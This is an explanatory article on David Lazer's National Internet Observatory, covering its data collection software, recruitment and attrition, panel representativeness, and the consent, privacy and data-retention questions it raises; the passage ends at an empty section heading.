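# David Lazer and the National Internet Observatory

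## Why Lazer and his colleagues built their own source of internet data

The National Internet Observatory is a research project at Northeastern University in Boston that records what volunteers in the United States see and do online. The volunteers install software on their computers or phones, and academic researchers can then analyse the records if the Observatory approves their proposals. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a US federal agency that funds basic research, has given it about $16.2 million.

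David Lazer, a professor of political science and computer sciences at Northeastern, leads the National Internet Observatory. He works in computational social science, the study of human behaviour through large digital records. He has published on misinformation and on algorithm audits, in which researchers infer how an automated system behaves from its outputs, without access to its internal workings. He is also a founding board member of the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, according to the Shorenstein Center's *David Lazer*. The Observatory grew out of his work on misinformation and audits, because he and his colleagues wanted to study internet companies without having to ask them for data.

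### Exposure and engagement

Exposure is what a platform shows a user, and engagement is what the user then does. Suppose a woman searches Google for a senator's name and gets ten links, two of them to fiercely partisan sites. The ten links are her exposure, and her click on one of the partisan links is her engagement.

If researchers only know that a user clicked on a partisan site, they cannot tell whether Google filled the page with such sites or the user picked one from a mostly neutral page. This matters for the long debate over "filter bubbles", the idea that algorithms feed people material that fits their existing views. If the page was neutral, changing the algorithm may not do much. In Northeastern University's *Unprecedented data collection project* (2022), Lazer said the aim was to learn "what people choose to do" on platforms and what the platforms do in return.

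Most researchers have worked with platform-sourced data, which an internet company supplies about activity on its own service. The data often come through an application programming interface (API), which lets outside software request data from the company. User-sourced data come from the devices of people who have agreed to share their data, a practice researchers also call data donation.

### The argument for asking users

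The Observatory's five core members, including Lazer, published their case in July 2023. *Enhancing the ethics of user-sourced online data collection and sharing* (Meyer, Basl and colleagues, 2023) begins with the point that only the platform and the user have direct access to what the platform shows that user. Anyone else has to get that information from one of them.

The platform has the fuller record, but companies share only part of it with researchers. Scientists made do with APIs that companies had built for developers of outside apps. The data were often unreliable and included little of what users actually see, which is the most important variable for many studies. Companies could also cut off access whenever they liked.

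Internet research had leaned heavily on data that was easy to get. In *Building a shared infrastructure to study the internet*, Quintana Mathé presents a count by members of Lazer's lab of internet papers in three leading American political science journals. Twitter was the dominant source. The lab then looked at a survey that asked more than 25,000 people which platforms they used, how often they used them and how often they posted. People spent most of their social media time on other platforms, and most of them posted little or nothing. A study of tweets therefore covers the minority who post, on a platform that most people don't use. The survey sample was not random and the answers were self-reported, so the exact proportions should be treated with some caution, but the mismatch is large.

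The computer scientist David Choffnes and the Observatory's director of data science, Scott Cambo, consider internet providers no better a source. In SIGCOMM's *NIO-VE*, the outline of a 2026 tutorial for computer network researchers, they point out that companies such as AT&T and Comcast sometimes share traffic records with a few collaborators on restrictive terms. Outsiders cannot check how the company drew its sample or how well its instruments work. Much of the data is too aggregated to link to particular users or apps, and each provider has data only on its own network.

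The remaining option is to collect data from users. A volunteer's browser can record activity on Google, YouTube and Amazon, whereas each company supplies data only from its own services. Researchers also decide what to collect, and they can link it to the same person's survey answers. Journalists and academics had gathered data this way for years, as Meyer and colleagues acknowledge. The team proposed a single, broader collection that many research groups would share, splitting the cost between them.

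The paper's example is a multi-year audit of political information on Google Search, which took thousands of hours of labour. Meyer and colleagues expected that shared data would let a team produce a similar study from far more data at "a tiny fraction of the cost".

This holds only if many teams use the Observatory. According to *Funding*, the list of grants on the website of Lazer's colleague Christo Wilson, the Russell Sage Foundation gave Wilson and two other researchers $172,057 in 2019 to study how algorithms and people each select political information. The Observatory's $16.2 million would have paid for about 94 grants of that size. The comparison is rough, and probably a little unfair, since the Observatory gathers more kinds of data over a longer period than any project on that budget could. Still, a handful of papers would not be enough to support the argument for sharing. It would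 take dozens of projects, or a few that nobody could have done otherwise.

Meyer and colleagues concede that a user-sourced dataset will be smaller than a platform's own and that the people who agree to take part may be unusual. The second problem is harder to fix, because people who let a university record their browsing may differ from others of the same age, sex and education, for instance in how much they worry about privacy. If a panel has too few older people, its managers can recruit more of them, but that won't correct such differences.

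Researchers who collect data from users still depend partly on the platforms. Companies keep changing their sites, so a program that copies information from a web page may later pick up something different, a difficulty that Meyer and colleagues raise in connection with privacy. A browser also receives only the finished page, so researchers cannot use it to collect posts that an algorithm ranked too low to display.

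The team still had large ambitions. Meyer and colleagues call user-sourced collection "the Hubble or the CERN of computational social science", after the space telescope and the European particle physics laboratory. Both are instruments that many research groups share because they are too expensive for one group alone. The comparison reasonably describes the Observatory's business model, but unlike Hubble, the Observatory can only study people who volunteer.

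### Other ways to get the data

Before the Observatory, a team that wanted exposure data usually built its own tool for one study. A typical study, *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (2022), examined who watches extremist videos on YouTube, using a browser extension from researchers at Northeastern, Dartmouth, Princeton and Exeter. Under the consent form, the extension was to uninstall itself after 31 December 2020, and only members of the research group could access the raw data.

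Researchers who collect data for a single study ask volunteers only for what that study needs, and then they stop. That is attractive to volunteers but wasteful for science, because the next team has to write its own software and recruit its own volunteers. Northeastern University's *Can we better understand online behavior?* (2021), which announced the Observatory, said that case-by-case collection produced separate silos and no wide view of life online, and that the expense of recruiting kept many scientists out.

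Research teams can share a collection tool while each keeps its own data. *GESIS Surf* (2026) describes an open-source browser extension and server software for recording web browsing over long periods, under a licence that lets other groups adapt the code. This saves each team the engineering and avoids one large central store of sensitive records, but each team still has to find and pay its own participants. Because their own observatory covers only the United States, Meyer and colleagues hoped for linked observatories in several countries, each working within its own law and customs.

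Working with a company solves the problem of scale, because the company has a record of what it showed every user, which no panel of volunteers can match. Meta entered a structured collaboration with academics to study the role of its platforms Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 US election, and the results appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in 2023. Meyer and colleagues call the collaboration "one powerful model", but object that it depended on Meta's willingness and that, when they wrote, no company, including Meta, had committed to doing it again. Scientists need a second measurement to know whether something has changed since 2020, and in this arrangement the company decides whether there will be one.

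Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, passed in 2022, requires the largest platforms and search engines to give data to vetted researchers who study systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections or public health. Detailed rules for data that are not already public took effect in October 2025. In principle, researchers can use the law to get data that no browser extension can collect, including internal records of how a platform ranks posts. But the company still prepares the data, and a study of what Americans see on Google would qualify only if it bore on risks in the EU. Legal access and user-sourced data seem to complement each other, since researchers can check what the company hands over against data from a panel of volunteers.

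### The closing of the APIs

In 2023 Twitter, now X, revoked academics' special access to its APIs and ended affordable access to a feed containing a tenth of all tweets. Quintana Mathé calls these and other losses a "rolling disaster". The others include Meta's data on the web addresses that people shared and its tool CrowdTangle, which researchers and journalists used to follow how public posts spread on Facebook and Instagram. Meta shut CrowdTangle down in August 2024.

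Lazer's team received its grant for the Observatory in 2021, while the academic API was still open, so the team did not build it in response to the API closures. Meyer and colleagues argue that the field needed independent methods long before the companies began to withdraw their APIs, because even when the APIs gave the most access, they left out what users saw. The closures made that argument more convincing. They also removed an easier alternative, so a researcher who would once have settled for tweets now has more reason to accept the Observatory's slower application process.

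Access had not recovered by 2026. The National Internet Observatory's *Beyond APIs* (2026), the outline of a tutorial that Lazer and two colleagues organised in May, refers to platforms that have "progressively restricted" their APIs, and adds that data on what people view on their phones are rarer still. The Observatory's staff have an interest in saying so, but the Observatory on Social Media (OSoMe) at Indiana University, a separate research centre, reports the same trend. In OSoMe's *Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026), its executive director, Caitlin Watkins, writes of "increasing barriers" to data, funding difficulties and the targeting of researchers for their work. She gives no figures, and she writes from the United States, where the European law helps least.

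### The team, the grant and the dates

Lazer, Wilson and Choffnes conceived the Observatory together and won its funding, according to the statement of contributions in Meyer and colleagues' paper. Michelle Meyer and John Basl conceived its ethics framework, the rules for consent and data access. People often refer to the Observatory as Lazer's, and he is its lead principal investigator, the scientist who answers to the funder.

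Their backgrounds, as described in the National Internet Observatory's *Our story*, match this division. Wilson is a computer scientist who works on online security and privacy and specialises in algorithm audits. His funding list includes a $743,000 NSF grant from 2014, held with Lazer and Alan Mislove, to study how websites personalise what they show. Choffnes studies networks and privacy, and leads the collection of data from phones. Basl is a moral philosopher at Northeastern who works on the ethics of AI and data, and Meyer is a bioethicist at Geisinger, a health system in Pennsylvania. The sociologist Jason Radford, who has worked with Lazer since 2014, is the organisation's managing director.

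Northeastern University announced the grant, then $15.7 million, on 7 October 2021. The grant is formally titled "Observatory for Online Human and Platform Behavior" and comes from an NSF programme that funds mid-sized research infrastructure, meaning shared scientific equipment. The Observatory began recruiting volunteers in late August 2022, according to a 1 September article from Northeastern's news service. It deployed its browser extension that November, according to the National Internet Observatory's *For Researchers*. Accounts that date the Observatory's start to 2023 are therefore slightly late.

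The grant is correctly reported as either $15,717,700, the original award, or $16,217,700, which includes a $500,000 supplement that began in January 2023. HigherGov, a database of government awards, lists the larger amount as obligated, meaning that the agency has formally committed it. The NSF committed the money in instalments, starting with just under $5 million.

Wilson's list and HigherGov both give 30 September 2026 as the end of the award. That date has passed, and it is unclear whether the NSF has extended the grant or another funder has taken over. HigherGov's entry dates from October 2023, so it would not record a later extension. On its homepage, *Helping researchers understand online behavior*, the National Internet Observatory credits the NSF for its support and asks visitors who would rather not join the panel to consider giving money. The case for the observatory depends on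 spreading a large cost over many users and years, so a gap in funding would be more serious than for an ordinary study, which can end when its paper comes out.

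## What the software records and who takes part

Participants can install a browser extension on a computer, an app on a phone, or both. The software sends its records over an encrypted connection to the Observatory's servers, which store them under a code instead of the participant's name. Survey answers go under the same code.

### On a computer

The extension runs in Chrome and Microsoft Edge. It collects activity data, HTML snapshots and embedded content, according to the National Internet Observatory's *Privacy Policy*.

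Activity data cover every website the participant visits and include the address of each page, which tab was in front, whether video or audio was playing, and whether anyone was using the browser. The last item helps distinguish reading from leaving a page open. In an ordinary browsing history, a news story left open during an hour's lunch would look like an hour of reading. According to Quintana Mathé's slides, the extension also records how people reached a page, for instance by following a link, typing the address or opening a bookmark.

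An HTML snapshot is a saved copy of a page's code as the browser displayed it. The extension takes snapshots only on selected sites. According to the National Internet Observatory's *Browser Extension Guide*, participants can open the list of sites from the extension's menu, and the list opens in a new tab whenever the Observatory changes it. Snapshots are the main record of exposure. Activity data would show that someone opened a page of search results, but only the snapshot contains the results.

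Embedded content means particular items that the extension copies from any site, such as banner advertisements, social media posts or text containing chosen keywords. Researchers can therefore study an advertisement on a local newspaper's site without saving the whole newspaper.

The developers have added sites to the snapshot list over time, so the record for each site starts on a different date. According to the version history on the extension's Chrome Web Store page, *National Internet Observatory*, snapshots began with search engines, followed by Amazon and YouTube. The developers later added Facebook, Reddit, ChatGPT, LinkedIn, Bluesky, Walmart and the chatbot Grok. By January 2026 they had also added Google's AI Mode, which answers searches in the style of a chatbot.

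The same version history lists fixes for ChatGPT in at least four releases, presumably because its pages kept changing. A researcher who finds a sudden drop in recorded chatbot conversations should probably check that history before drawing conclusions.

### On a phone

A browser extension on a computer has no access to phone apps, where people do much of their scrolling. The Observatory's phone app instead uses a virtual private network (VPN). People normally use a VPN to send their internet traffic through an encrypted connection to another network. The phone has to pass its traffic to the VPN app for this to work, so the app can also log it.

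The Observatory's app logs which services the phone contacts, when, and how much data they exchange. It does not record the content of the traffic, according to the Observatory's own description of the Android app, which appears in AppGoblin's *NIO Mobile*. The amount of data is still informative, since a video stream involves far more than a news article. Network researchers call each exchange between a device and a server a flow. Choffnes and Cambo planned to let people explore summaries of these flows at their SIGCOMM tutorial.

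On Android, the app also records how often the participant opens each app and how long they use it. It collects location to confirm that the participant is in the United States and to offer surveys about particular regions. If the participant agrees, it can read text on the screen, including posts and articles, through Android's accessibility services. Google built these for tools such as screen readers, which read a display aloud to blind users. The on-screen text is the Observatory's nearest equivalent on a phone to an HTML snapshot.

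Apple does not offer ordinary apps a similar way to read what another app displays. An iPhone's traffic can show that its owner was using Instagram, but not which posts appeared. The Observatory's privacy policy lists the phone data for both systems together, so it is unclear how much less data an iPhone supplies. The app does not run on iPads.

Many phones also stop background programs to save battery. This often shuts down the app, whose VPN has to run all the time. Participants have to find and change the right setting themselves, and the National Internet Observatory's *FAQ* has separate instructions for seven manufacturers. Google's own phones should not stop the app by default, while Samsung's battery settings are among the most restrictive. Most Nokia phones have a separate program that closes background services.

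These gaps are hard to interpret, because an evening without records might mean that someone put the phone away or that the phone stopped the app. The gaps are also unlikely to be random, since they depend on the make of phone, and people with different incomes buy different phones. Outside researchers have had little chance to find out how serious this is, because in May 2026 the National Internet Observatory still listed mobile app use among the datasets it had yet to release.

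### The surveys

A survey at enrolment asks about demographics, web use and media preferences. According to Quintana Mathé's slides, participants then receive a 15-minute survey every other month, which pays $3, and a survey of a few minutes every week or two, which pays $1. Someone who answered all of them would earn roughly $44 to $70 a year.

The longer surveys between December 2023 and November 2024 covered mental health, politics and psychology, with one before the US election and another after it. About 55% of participants responded, which is respectable for an online panel, but a study that needs answers from more than one survey loses more participants. The politics survey of August 2024 had 4,401 respondents, and only 824 of them had completed the psychology survey in June. Much of the difference presumably comes from people who had not yet joined in June.

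### One search, from start to finish

Suppose the woman who searched Google for a senator's name, got ten links and clicked on a partisan site is a participant using Chrome on her own laptop. When the results page loads, the extension adds the page's address and the time to her activity data. It also takes a snapshot that records her exposure, meaning the ten links in order and any advertisements or AI-written summary.

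While she reads, the activity data show that the tab is in front and that she is at the computer. When she clicks, they record her engagement, which consists of the partisan site's address, how she got there (by following a link), and how long she stays. The extension does not save the article unless the site is on the snapshot list, though it may copy an advertisement or a passage with a chosen keyword. Her survey answers supply her age, education and politics.

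Even here, the snapshot contains only what was on the page. She may have read three of the ten links and ignored the rest, but a researcher would normally count all ten as exposure.

The software records much less if she searches another way. The extension collects nothing from a private window, and it does not run in Firefox or Safari. If she uses her phone, the VPN can log that she contacted Google and then the partisan site, but not her search terms or the ten links. On an Android phone, the software may also record some of the text on the screen. If she uses her work computer or her husband's tablet, and neither has the software, there is no record of the search.

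This can produce errors as well as gaps. If she sees the link at home and visits the site from work the next morning, it will look in the data as if she saw the link and wasn't interested. Other browsing studies have the same weakness. Pew Research Center (2025) warned that its study of visits to AI-related web pages might have missed browsing on work devices. Pew's data also covered only web browsers, so the Observatory's phone app fills a gap.

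### Recruitment, payment and attrition

The Observatory recruits through online advertisements. People who respond download the software, go through a consent process that includes a short quiz, and complete the first survey. This takes 10 to 20 minutes, according to the Observatory's sign-up page, *Join Today!*, and data collection begins only afterwards. Participants receive $10 for using one app or the extension for at least 30 days, or $15 for using more than one. Another Observatory sign-up page offers a flat $10 and does not mention an iPhone app, so it is probably older.

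These terms differ from the plan in the Observatory's FAQ, which was to combine paid panellists from professional survey companies with unpaid volunteers. The Observatory now offers payment to anyone who joins through its sign-up page.

Quintana Mathé gives two costs for each participant who stays active for 30 days, one of $55 and the other of $15 to $23, plus a $10 incentive in each case. The average was about $50 per participant, which is cheap for such detailed data, but an average of roughly 21% of participants dropped out each month.

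If that rate were constant, 79% of a group would remain after one month, 79% of those after two, and about 24% of the original group after six. Of 1,000 people who joined in May 2024, about 240 would still have been sending data at the November election, and about 60 after a year. People usually leave a panel fastest at the beginning, so those who stay through the first few months may last longer than this calculation implies. Even so, a study that follows the same people for a year would probably lose most of them.

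Attrition also makes a large panel expensive to maintain. To keep 2,500 people active, the Observatory would have to replace about 525 a month, at a cost of about $315,000 a year. Keeping 20,000 active would cost around $2.5 million a year, compared with an average of about $3.1 million a year from the original NSF grant of $15.7 million over five years. Recruiting at that scale would probably cost more per person too, once the people who are easiest to persuade had been recruited.

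This may be why the panel is smaller than the team first intended. In *David Lazer Discusses National Internet Observatory Project*, Stening reported for the university's news service that the project would monitor "tens of thousands of volunteer users". By spring 2026 the National Internet Observatory had collected browsing data from about 10,000 people, of whom 2,000 to 3,000 were active. There seems to be no more precise figure since then. The description of an August 2026 workshop, *Studying social experiences online with the National Internet Observatory*, refers only to "thousands of participants".

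The panel may once have been larger. The percentages and head counts in Quintana Mathé's slides imply about 6,500 active participants in late 2024. The Observatory concentrated on the 2024 election, so a drop afterwards would make sense, although the slides may use a looser definition of "active". Far more people install the software than keep using it. AppGoblin estimates that the Android app has been installed about 20,500 times since October 2023 but has only about 1,100 monthly users.

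### How closely the panel resembles the country

Quintana Mathé compares the panel with national figures. For political views, those figures come from the 2020 American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of voters.

| Group | Observatory panel, late 2024 | National figure |
|---|---|---|
| High school education or less | 17% | 38% |
| Hispanic | 7% | 19% |
| Black | 20% | 14% |
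| Aged 50 to 64 | 16% | 24% |
| Aged 65 and over | 7% | 22% |
| Income above $100,000 | 29% | 34% |
| Extremely liberal | 13% | 5% |
| Conservative | 11% | 22% |

The shortage of older people is the most serious mismatch for research on news and politics, because older Americans vote at high rates and follow the news closely. Hispanic participants are also scarce, even though the extension has a Spanish version. The panel also leans left. With the milder and stronger versions of each label combined, 46% of the panel is liberal, compared with 33% nationally, and 26% is conservative, compared with 40% nationally.

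The panel also includes many professional survey takers, who regularly answer online surveys for money. An advertisement offering $10 for installing an app is likely to attract them. They probably spend more time online than most people, and part of their browsing is for other surveys.

Researchers can correct some of this by weighting, which means counting people from underrepresented groups more heavily. People aged 65 and over are 22% of the country and 7% of the panel, so each of them gets a weight of 22 divided by 7, or about 3.1. Each younger participant gets a weight of 78 divided by 93, or about 0.84. If 60% of the older participants and 20% of the younger ones visited a certain news site, the estimate for the country would be about 23% without weighting and 29% with it.

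Weighting reduces precision because each older participant's habits count three times over. By a standard approximation from the statistician Leslie Kish, weighting 6,500 people on age alone leaves about as much precision as an unweighted sample of 4,800. A panel of 2,500 with the same make-up would have about 175 people aged 65 or over. If age and ethnicity were unrelated, about a dozen of them would be Hispanic, too few to support any conclusion about older Hispanic Americans.

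Weighting also assumes that older people in the panel behave like older people outside it, which is hard to defend here. A 70-year-old who answers an online advertisement, installs tracking software and adjusts her phone's battery settings is probably more comfortable with technology than most people her age. Counting her three times gives the panel the right share of older people, but it does not represent those who go online only to read email. Researchers can add education and ideology to the weights, because the surveys ask about them, but not traits that nobody measured or whether someone is a professional survey taker, for which there is no census figure to match.

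The panel may give a poor estimate of the share of Americans who use chatbots. It is more reliable for comparing what Google showed each participant with what that person clicked, because both measurements come from the same people, although the size of the difference could still vary between this panel and the public.

In his slides, Quintana Mathé proposes comparing the Observatory's survey answers with those from large national surveys, and its browsing data with figures from the audience measurement companies Nielsen and Comscore. The browsing comparison would be useful but not decisive, because commercial browsing panels also consist of people who agreed to be tracked.

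The most ambitious proposal was to recruit a probability sample, possibly in 2025 with NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. For its own panel, NORC selects households at random, each with a known, non-zero chance of selection, according to its *AmeriSpeak Technical Overview*. Quintana Mathé described this option as expensive and the partnership as only "potential". The plan does not appear to have gone ahead, as the Observatory's 2026 call for research proposals does not mention such a sample. It would not have removed self-selection, because many of the people NORC invited would have refused to install the software. But researchers could have used the survey answers NORC already has from its panel members to see how those who refused differed from those who agreed.

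## Consent, privacy and the risks that remain

Anyone who joins the panel gives a university a detailed record of their online activity. Federal research rules offer some protection, but Meyer and colleagues judged them inadequate for a project of this kind and drew up a stricter framework. The Observatory has adopted most of the parts of the framework that concern participants.

### Gaps in the Common Rule

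The Common Rule, the US federal policy on human-subjects research, dates from the 1970s, when regulators had medical and behavioural experiments in mind. They have substantially overhauled it only once. It covers the Observatory's recruitment and data collection, so the study needed approval from an institutional review board (IRB), the committee that reviews an institution's research on people. Northeastern's IRB approved the study.

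Under the rule, researchers must tell people about a study and its risks, but they don't have to check that anyone has understood. IRBs usually consider only the risks to participants, not to bystanders such as a participant's friends. The rule also directs them to ignore the long-range effects of applying the research, for example on public policy.

The rule can stop applying once researchers share the data. Suppose the woman who searched for a senator's name is in the panel, and a political scientist at another university wants to analyse her searches. He never contacts her, and her records carry a code instead of her name. The rule treats data as identifiable only if the researcher could "readily" ascertain who the person is, and he could not. Legally he is not studying a human subject, so no IRB has to review his project, even if he could work out her identity with some effort. If the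 data did count as identifiable, he might still avoid review, because the rule protects only private information, and it is debatable whether data that people gave for wide sharing are private.

An ordinary study may never run into this problem, but most of the Observatory's research does, because the Observatory exists so that other people can reuse its data.

### The 2023 framework

The team first worked with an outside ethics advisory board to list the ways the project could go right or wrong. Most of the list came under five aims, which Meyer and colleagues call "ends": protecting the privacy of participants and bystanders, ensuring scientifically and socially responsible use of the data, making researchers follow the rules, respecting participants' autonomy, and being open with everyone involved. The team then looked for feasible safeguards for each aim.

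The Observatory's researchers borrowed their approach to consent from biobanks, which store tissue samples and health records for studies not yet planned. Biobank donors usually consent to a broad category of research, such as anything on human health, and the Observatory's participants give similarly broad consent. A genetic sample also contains information about the donor's relatives, much as a participant's Facebook feed contains posts by friends.

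Meyer and colleagues call the result a "Swiss cheese" model, in which each safeguard has holes but several layers together should stop most harm. Three safeguards that each fail independently one time in ten would all fail together only one time in a thousand. But the layers are not fully independent, because researcher training, signed agreements and audits all rely on the Observatory's staff to run them well. None of these three would do much against a court order or a hacker, so a particular risk can have only one or two layers of protection even when the list of safeguards is long. The advisory board cannot block a decision, since its members act "in an advisory capacity only", according to the National Internet Observatory's *about us* page.

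### Joining the panel

Prospective participants go through an electronic consent form with one main idea on each screen and pop-up windows for more detail. They also answer seven teach-back questions, which check their understanding. Quintana Mathé gives the example of a true-or-false question that tests whether people know that nobody can guarantee a participant is completely unidentifiable. The form shows the right answer after each response. People need at least five correct answers to enrol, and those who get fewer have to answer the same seven questions again.

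This is more than the Common Rule requires, but the test is easy to pass. A person can pass with two wrong answers, including one on the question about being identifiable. If all seven questions are true or false, someone who guesses has a 23% chance of passing the first time. The second attempt should be easy for anyone who remembers the answers they have just seen. Many of the panel's members are professional survey takers, who have a financial incentive to pass and a lot of practice at clicking through forms.

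The Observatory could find out how well its consent process works. Under its privacy policy, it may record how long people spend on each consent screen, which questions they get wrong and whether they open the optional screens. It may keep this information even about people who decide not to join. This seems to conflict with the Observatory's promise on its sign-up page not to collect people's data until they finish enrolling, although the promise presumably refers to browsing data.

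Meyer and colleagues wanted consent to continue after enrolment. Participants would get reminders that they were in the study, and could consult a public list of projects and leave if they disliked what they read. Quintana Mathé's slides include the reminders, though it is unclear how often the Observatory sends them. The list was still empty when he made the slides. By August 2026 the National Internet Observatory's *Approved Projects* page had 53 entries, so the team has mostly kept the promise of a public list. Fourteen entries have no description, and one appears only as "DISCO", with no explanation that it stands for "Depression, Isolation, and Social Connectivity Online".

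Participants cannot refuse a particular study, because the Observatory does not ask for their consent again when it approves one. Someone who objects to the depression research has to leave the panel, and the researchers may still use the data she has already given.

Participants can open a private window to keep something out of the record. The developers later added a pause button, according to the version history on the Chrome Web Store. Both work only if people think of them beforehand, and few people plan a worried search about a lump. On a phone, the VPN keeps logging even in a private window, so users have to switch the VPN off.

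The team promised to recruit extra people from underrepresented groups but has clearly fallen short, as the panel has too few older and Hispanic members. The extra recruitment was meant partly to protect privacy, since a participant is harder to identify among many similar people. A 70-year-old Hispanic man from a small state may be the only person of that description in the data.

### Pseudonymous, not anonymous

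The National Internet Observatory's records are pseudonymous, with codes such as "Participant #672uYdzNgQjN", an example from its FAQ, replacing participants' names. Researchers need these codes to follow one person's behaviour over time. The FAQ does not promise that the data are anonymous, meaning impossible to trace to a person, because the content itself can identify people. In the Observatory's own example, a participant searches Google for their own name, and the extension records the search, which adds the name to the dataset. The Observatory admits that it cannot remove all such information.

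The Observatory is less careful in its description of the Android app. According to AppGoblin's copy of that description, it promises that researchers get the data "without any identifying information", which contradicts the correct answer to the teach-back question. On the Chrome listing, the developers promise only to do their best to remove such information.

The security measures are conventional. The Observatory encrypts data in transit and keeps its servers behind firewalls in a data centre that only staff with key cards can enter. Staff and approved researchers have to log in, and the system records all access. In the FAQ, the Observatory calls the risk to participants "minimal" and theft of the data very unlikely. It may be right about theft, but Meyer and colleagues write that nobody can fully disclose the project's risks in advance, because some of them will change.

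### Abortion searches and subpoenas

Meyer and colleagues give abortion as an example of a changing risk. Before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in June 2022, an American who searched for how to end a pregnancy mainly risked embarrassment if the search became public. Soon afterwards, by their account, some states made it a crime to share information online about how to get an abortion, and records of such activity became a legal risk. The Observatory deployed its extension about five months after the ruling, so even its first participants could have known about this change. But it plans to keep their data indefinitely, and the law will change again.

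Researchers are already interested in this part of the data. A project at the University of Wisconsin–Madison examines how people search for reproductive health information and the results they get from search engines and chatbots. The project could show whether people get accurate answers, but it requires records of searches that a prosecutor might also want.

The main protection is a Certificate of Confidentiality from the National Institutes of Health, the US medical research agency. According to the privacy policy, in legal proceedings the certificate bars the Observatory from releasing data that may identify a participant, even under subpoena, unless the participant agrees. It covers civil and criminal cases at the federal, state and local levels. It does not override laws that require people to report child abuse, some infectious diseases or threats of harm, or stop a government sponsor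 from checking records.

Other documents are less reassuring. The Chrome listing makes an exception for disclosures required by law. In its *Terms of Service* (2022), the National Internet Observatory reserves the right to cooperate with the police over anyone it believes has broken the terms. This is probably boilerplate, since a federal certificate should take precedence over a website's terms, but a participant who read only the terms would get the wrong impression.

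A prosecutor could probably get the same search more easily from Google. The Observatory's copy still adds risk, because a participant who deletes her Google history cannot count on the Observatory to delete its copy. The Observatory also holds her searches alongside her other browsing and her answers to questions about mental health.

### Friends and chatbots

A participant's friends have less protection. When he scrolls through Facebook on his computer, a snapshot can include a friend's post about her divorce. She has not consented, probably doesn't know the Observatory has the post, and cannot pause the collection. If she deletes the post, the snapshot remains. Meyer and colleagues accept some of this as unavoidable, because researchers cannot study what an algorithm shows someone without collecting what other people wrote. They rely on restrictions on the researchers to protect people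 like her. The privacy policy describes the certificate as covering the participant's own data and doesn't mention other people's, so it is unclear whether the certificate would protect the friend.

Removing the text would protect her, but researchers would lose a lot of information. Zhao, Magu and colleagues (2026) explain this loss in *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* with the example of Dona, a tool that keeps the time and length of people's messages and discards the words. Researchers can use such data to measure whether a conversation is one-sided, but not to tell support from hostility. They would also need the text of Facebook posts to study false health claims.

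Chatbots make the problem worse because people tell ChatGPT things, often about others, that they would never type into a search box. A woman who asks ChatGPT how to deal with her husband's drinking gives the Observatory information about his health that he never posted anywhere. Quintana Mathé lists "avoid collecting private data" among the safeguards, which is hard to reconcile with collecting these conversations.

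By May 2026, researchers could apply to the National Internet Observatory for access to participants' conversations with ChatGPT and Gemini. One approved project, KIND-AI, studies chatbot conversations alongside browsing records and survey responses, and covers users' mental health and personality. Another examines whether chatbots narrow the way people explore their own politics, religion or mental health.

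The first participants could hardly have expected the Observatory to save chatbot pages. It deployed its extension in the month OpenAI released ChatGPT and began saving those pages only later. Participants see the new snapshot list in a tab, but they can easily close it without reading it, and the Observatory keeps collecting if they don't respond. The privacy policy on its website dates from May 2023, before Google released Gemini.

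### Leaving the study

Participants can leave at any time by uninstalling the software and emailing the Observatory, which then stops collecting their data. Its documents differ on what happens to the records it already has.

| Document | Data already collected |
|---|---|
| Terms of service, July 2022 | The participant owns the data but grants a perpetual, irrevocable licence to use them for research |
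| Privacy policy, May 2023 | The Observatory may keep and use the data indefinitely, and handles deletion requests "as required by applicable law" |
| FAQ, undated | The Observatory keeps the data indefinitely |
| Chrome listing, updated January 2026 | The participant may ask the Observatory to delete all data from their browser |

These are compatible if people can request deletion without being entitled to it, but few people would read the Chrome listing that way. The same sentence appears in the consent form for the 2020 study of extremist videos, *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist*. The developers may have carried it over from a project that had an end date.

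The consent form that each participant signs could resolve the conflict, because it takes precedence under the privacy policy. The Observatory does not appear to publish the form outside the enrolment process, so the conflict remains for anyone deciding whether to join.

The Observatory's stated reason for keeping everything is that it has to distinguish people who have opted in from people who have opted out. That requires an email address and a record of the decision, not years of browsing history. A better reason is that roughly a fifth of participants drop out each month, so if the Observatory erased everyone who left, it would soon have little past data, and nobody could check earlier results. But most of these people presumably just lose interest, and deleting the records of only the few who ask would do much less harm to research. The Observatory cannot do this for de-identified data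 it has already shared, because it can no longer tell whose data they are. However, its policy also lets it keep data that it can still trace to the person who left.

In the 2022 terms, the Observatory also warns that it cannot guarantee that researchers will keep participants' information confidential. It requires confidentiality and has some control because researchers work on its servers. But a researcher can still remember or write down what is on the screen, so the warning is fair. The warning would be more useful on a consent screen than in the terms of service, which few people read.

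### Filtering data before upload

The Observatory largely collects data first and then restricts who can use them. GESIS, a German social science institute, built its browser extension to remove some data before they leave the participant's computer. According to *GESIS Surf*, the extension checks each website against a list of rules. On a bank or webmail site, it sends only the site's name. On a pornography site, it hides even the name but still records where on the page the person clicked. Participants can also turn on a private mode, which ends automatically after 15 minutes so that nobody leaves it on by accident. More than 1,000 people have taken part over more than two years.

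Nobody can steal, subpoena or misuse data that never reached a server, but researchers cannot recover them later. If the institute puts a health site on the restricted list, for example, a researcher cannot go back to see what its visitors read. The Observatory, by contrast, can use its stored snapshots to study questions that nobody had thought of when it collected them.

The German design is less cautious than the Observatory's about sites that are not on its list. GESIS Surf saves everything from those sites, including full copies of pages, whereas the Observatory saves full copies only from sites on its own list. If a participant visited the website of a small abortion clinic that neither team had thought of, GESIS Surf would save the page, while the Observatory would normally save its address and perhaps a passage with a chosen keyword. GESIS Surf is more cautious about her bank's site,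 where it would send only the bank's name, while the Observatory would record the address of each page. Neither design does much to protect sensitive Google searches, because blocking Google would also remove data that many studies need.

Participants can have more control than either system gives them. Zhao and colleagues built CANDOR, in which people download their own archives from the platforms and choose which platforms, kinds of data and periods to share. That takes effort, and many people give up. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of more than 900 German Facebook users in which about 80% were willing to donate their data, but only about a third of those managed it. The Observatory's software runs in the background, so participants have less to do once they have installed it, but also fewer occasions to think about what they are sharing.

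Zhao and colleagues recommend collecting the least intrusive form of data that can still answer the research question. A team with one question can work out which data it needs, but the Observatory collects data for dozens of studies, many of them proposed only after the data was collected. It therefore has a reason to keep more than any single study needs. That reason is weak for banking and webmail sites. If the Observatory does not already do so, it could shorten the web addresses of pages on those sites to the site's name before upload, with little loss to research.

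## How outside researchers use the data and what it has shown

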